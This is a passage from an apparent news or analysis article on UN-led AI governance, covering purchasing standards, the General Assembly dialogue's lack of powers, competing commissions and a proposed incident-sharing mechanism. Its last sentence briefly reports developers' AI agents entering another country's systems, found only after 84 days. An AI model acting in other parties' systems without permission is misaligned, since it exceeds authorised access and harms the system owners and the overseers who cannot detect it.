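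Aneja and Gupta are wary of treating access as the goal, which they argue avoids the questions of who profits from spreading a risky technology and whether it helps at all. They want the dialogue to work towards compulsory disclosure and enforceable limits, and to give regulators practical tools such as purchasing standards. Purchasing standards are promising because a government doesn't need agreement from Washington or a frontier developer to refuse to buy a model that lacks an independent safety report. A developer might ignore one small country that did this, but would find it harder to ignore thirty countries with the same purchasing rule.

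### Broad membership, little power

The dialogue's defenders can argue that it could include so many countries only because it has no powers. Many governments would have refused to join a body that could block an American or Chinese model, and the United States and China would probably have refused first. A forum without powers can still agree on shared terms and evidence that national regulators use later. When Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, was asked in Geneva how the UN could offer poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table", she replied that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

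GPT-5.6 went on public sale on 9 July, two days after the Geneva meeting closed. The US Commerce Department had approved the launch, and the 163 delegations had no part in that decision.

Smaller groups have tried to move faster, but their membership is less balanced. On 2 July, days before the Geneva meeting, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state from Rwanda, Nigeria and Estonia and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The signatories of an open letter complained that it had no members from civil society or universities. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries have signed its founding agreement. The organization may offer poorer countries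 more technology than the UN can, but they would still depend on a country with its own frontier developers.

The dialogue's next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. Before the Assembly decides whether to continue, the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek agreement among governments on priorities. One priority could be a place for countries to share information about serious AI incidents, which the advisory body proposed in its 2024 report but the Assembly left out of the dialogue's terms. If developers also had to notify any country whose systems their agents entered, a government without a frontier developer would not have to wait 84 days to find out, as Australia did.
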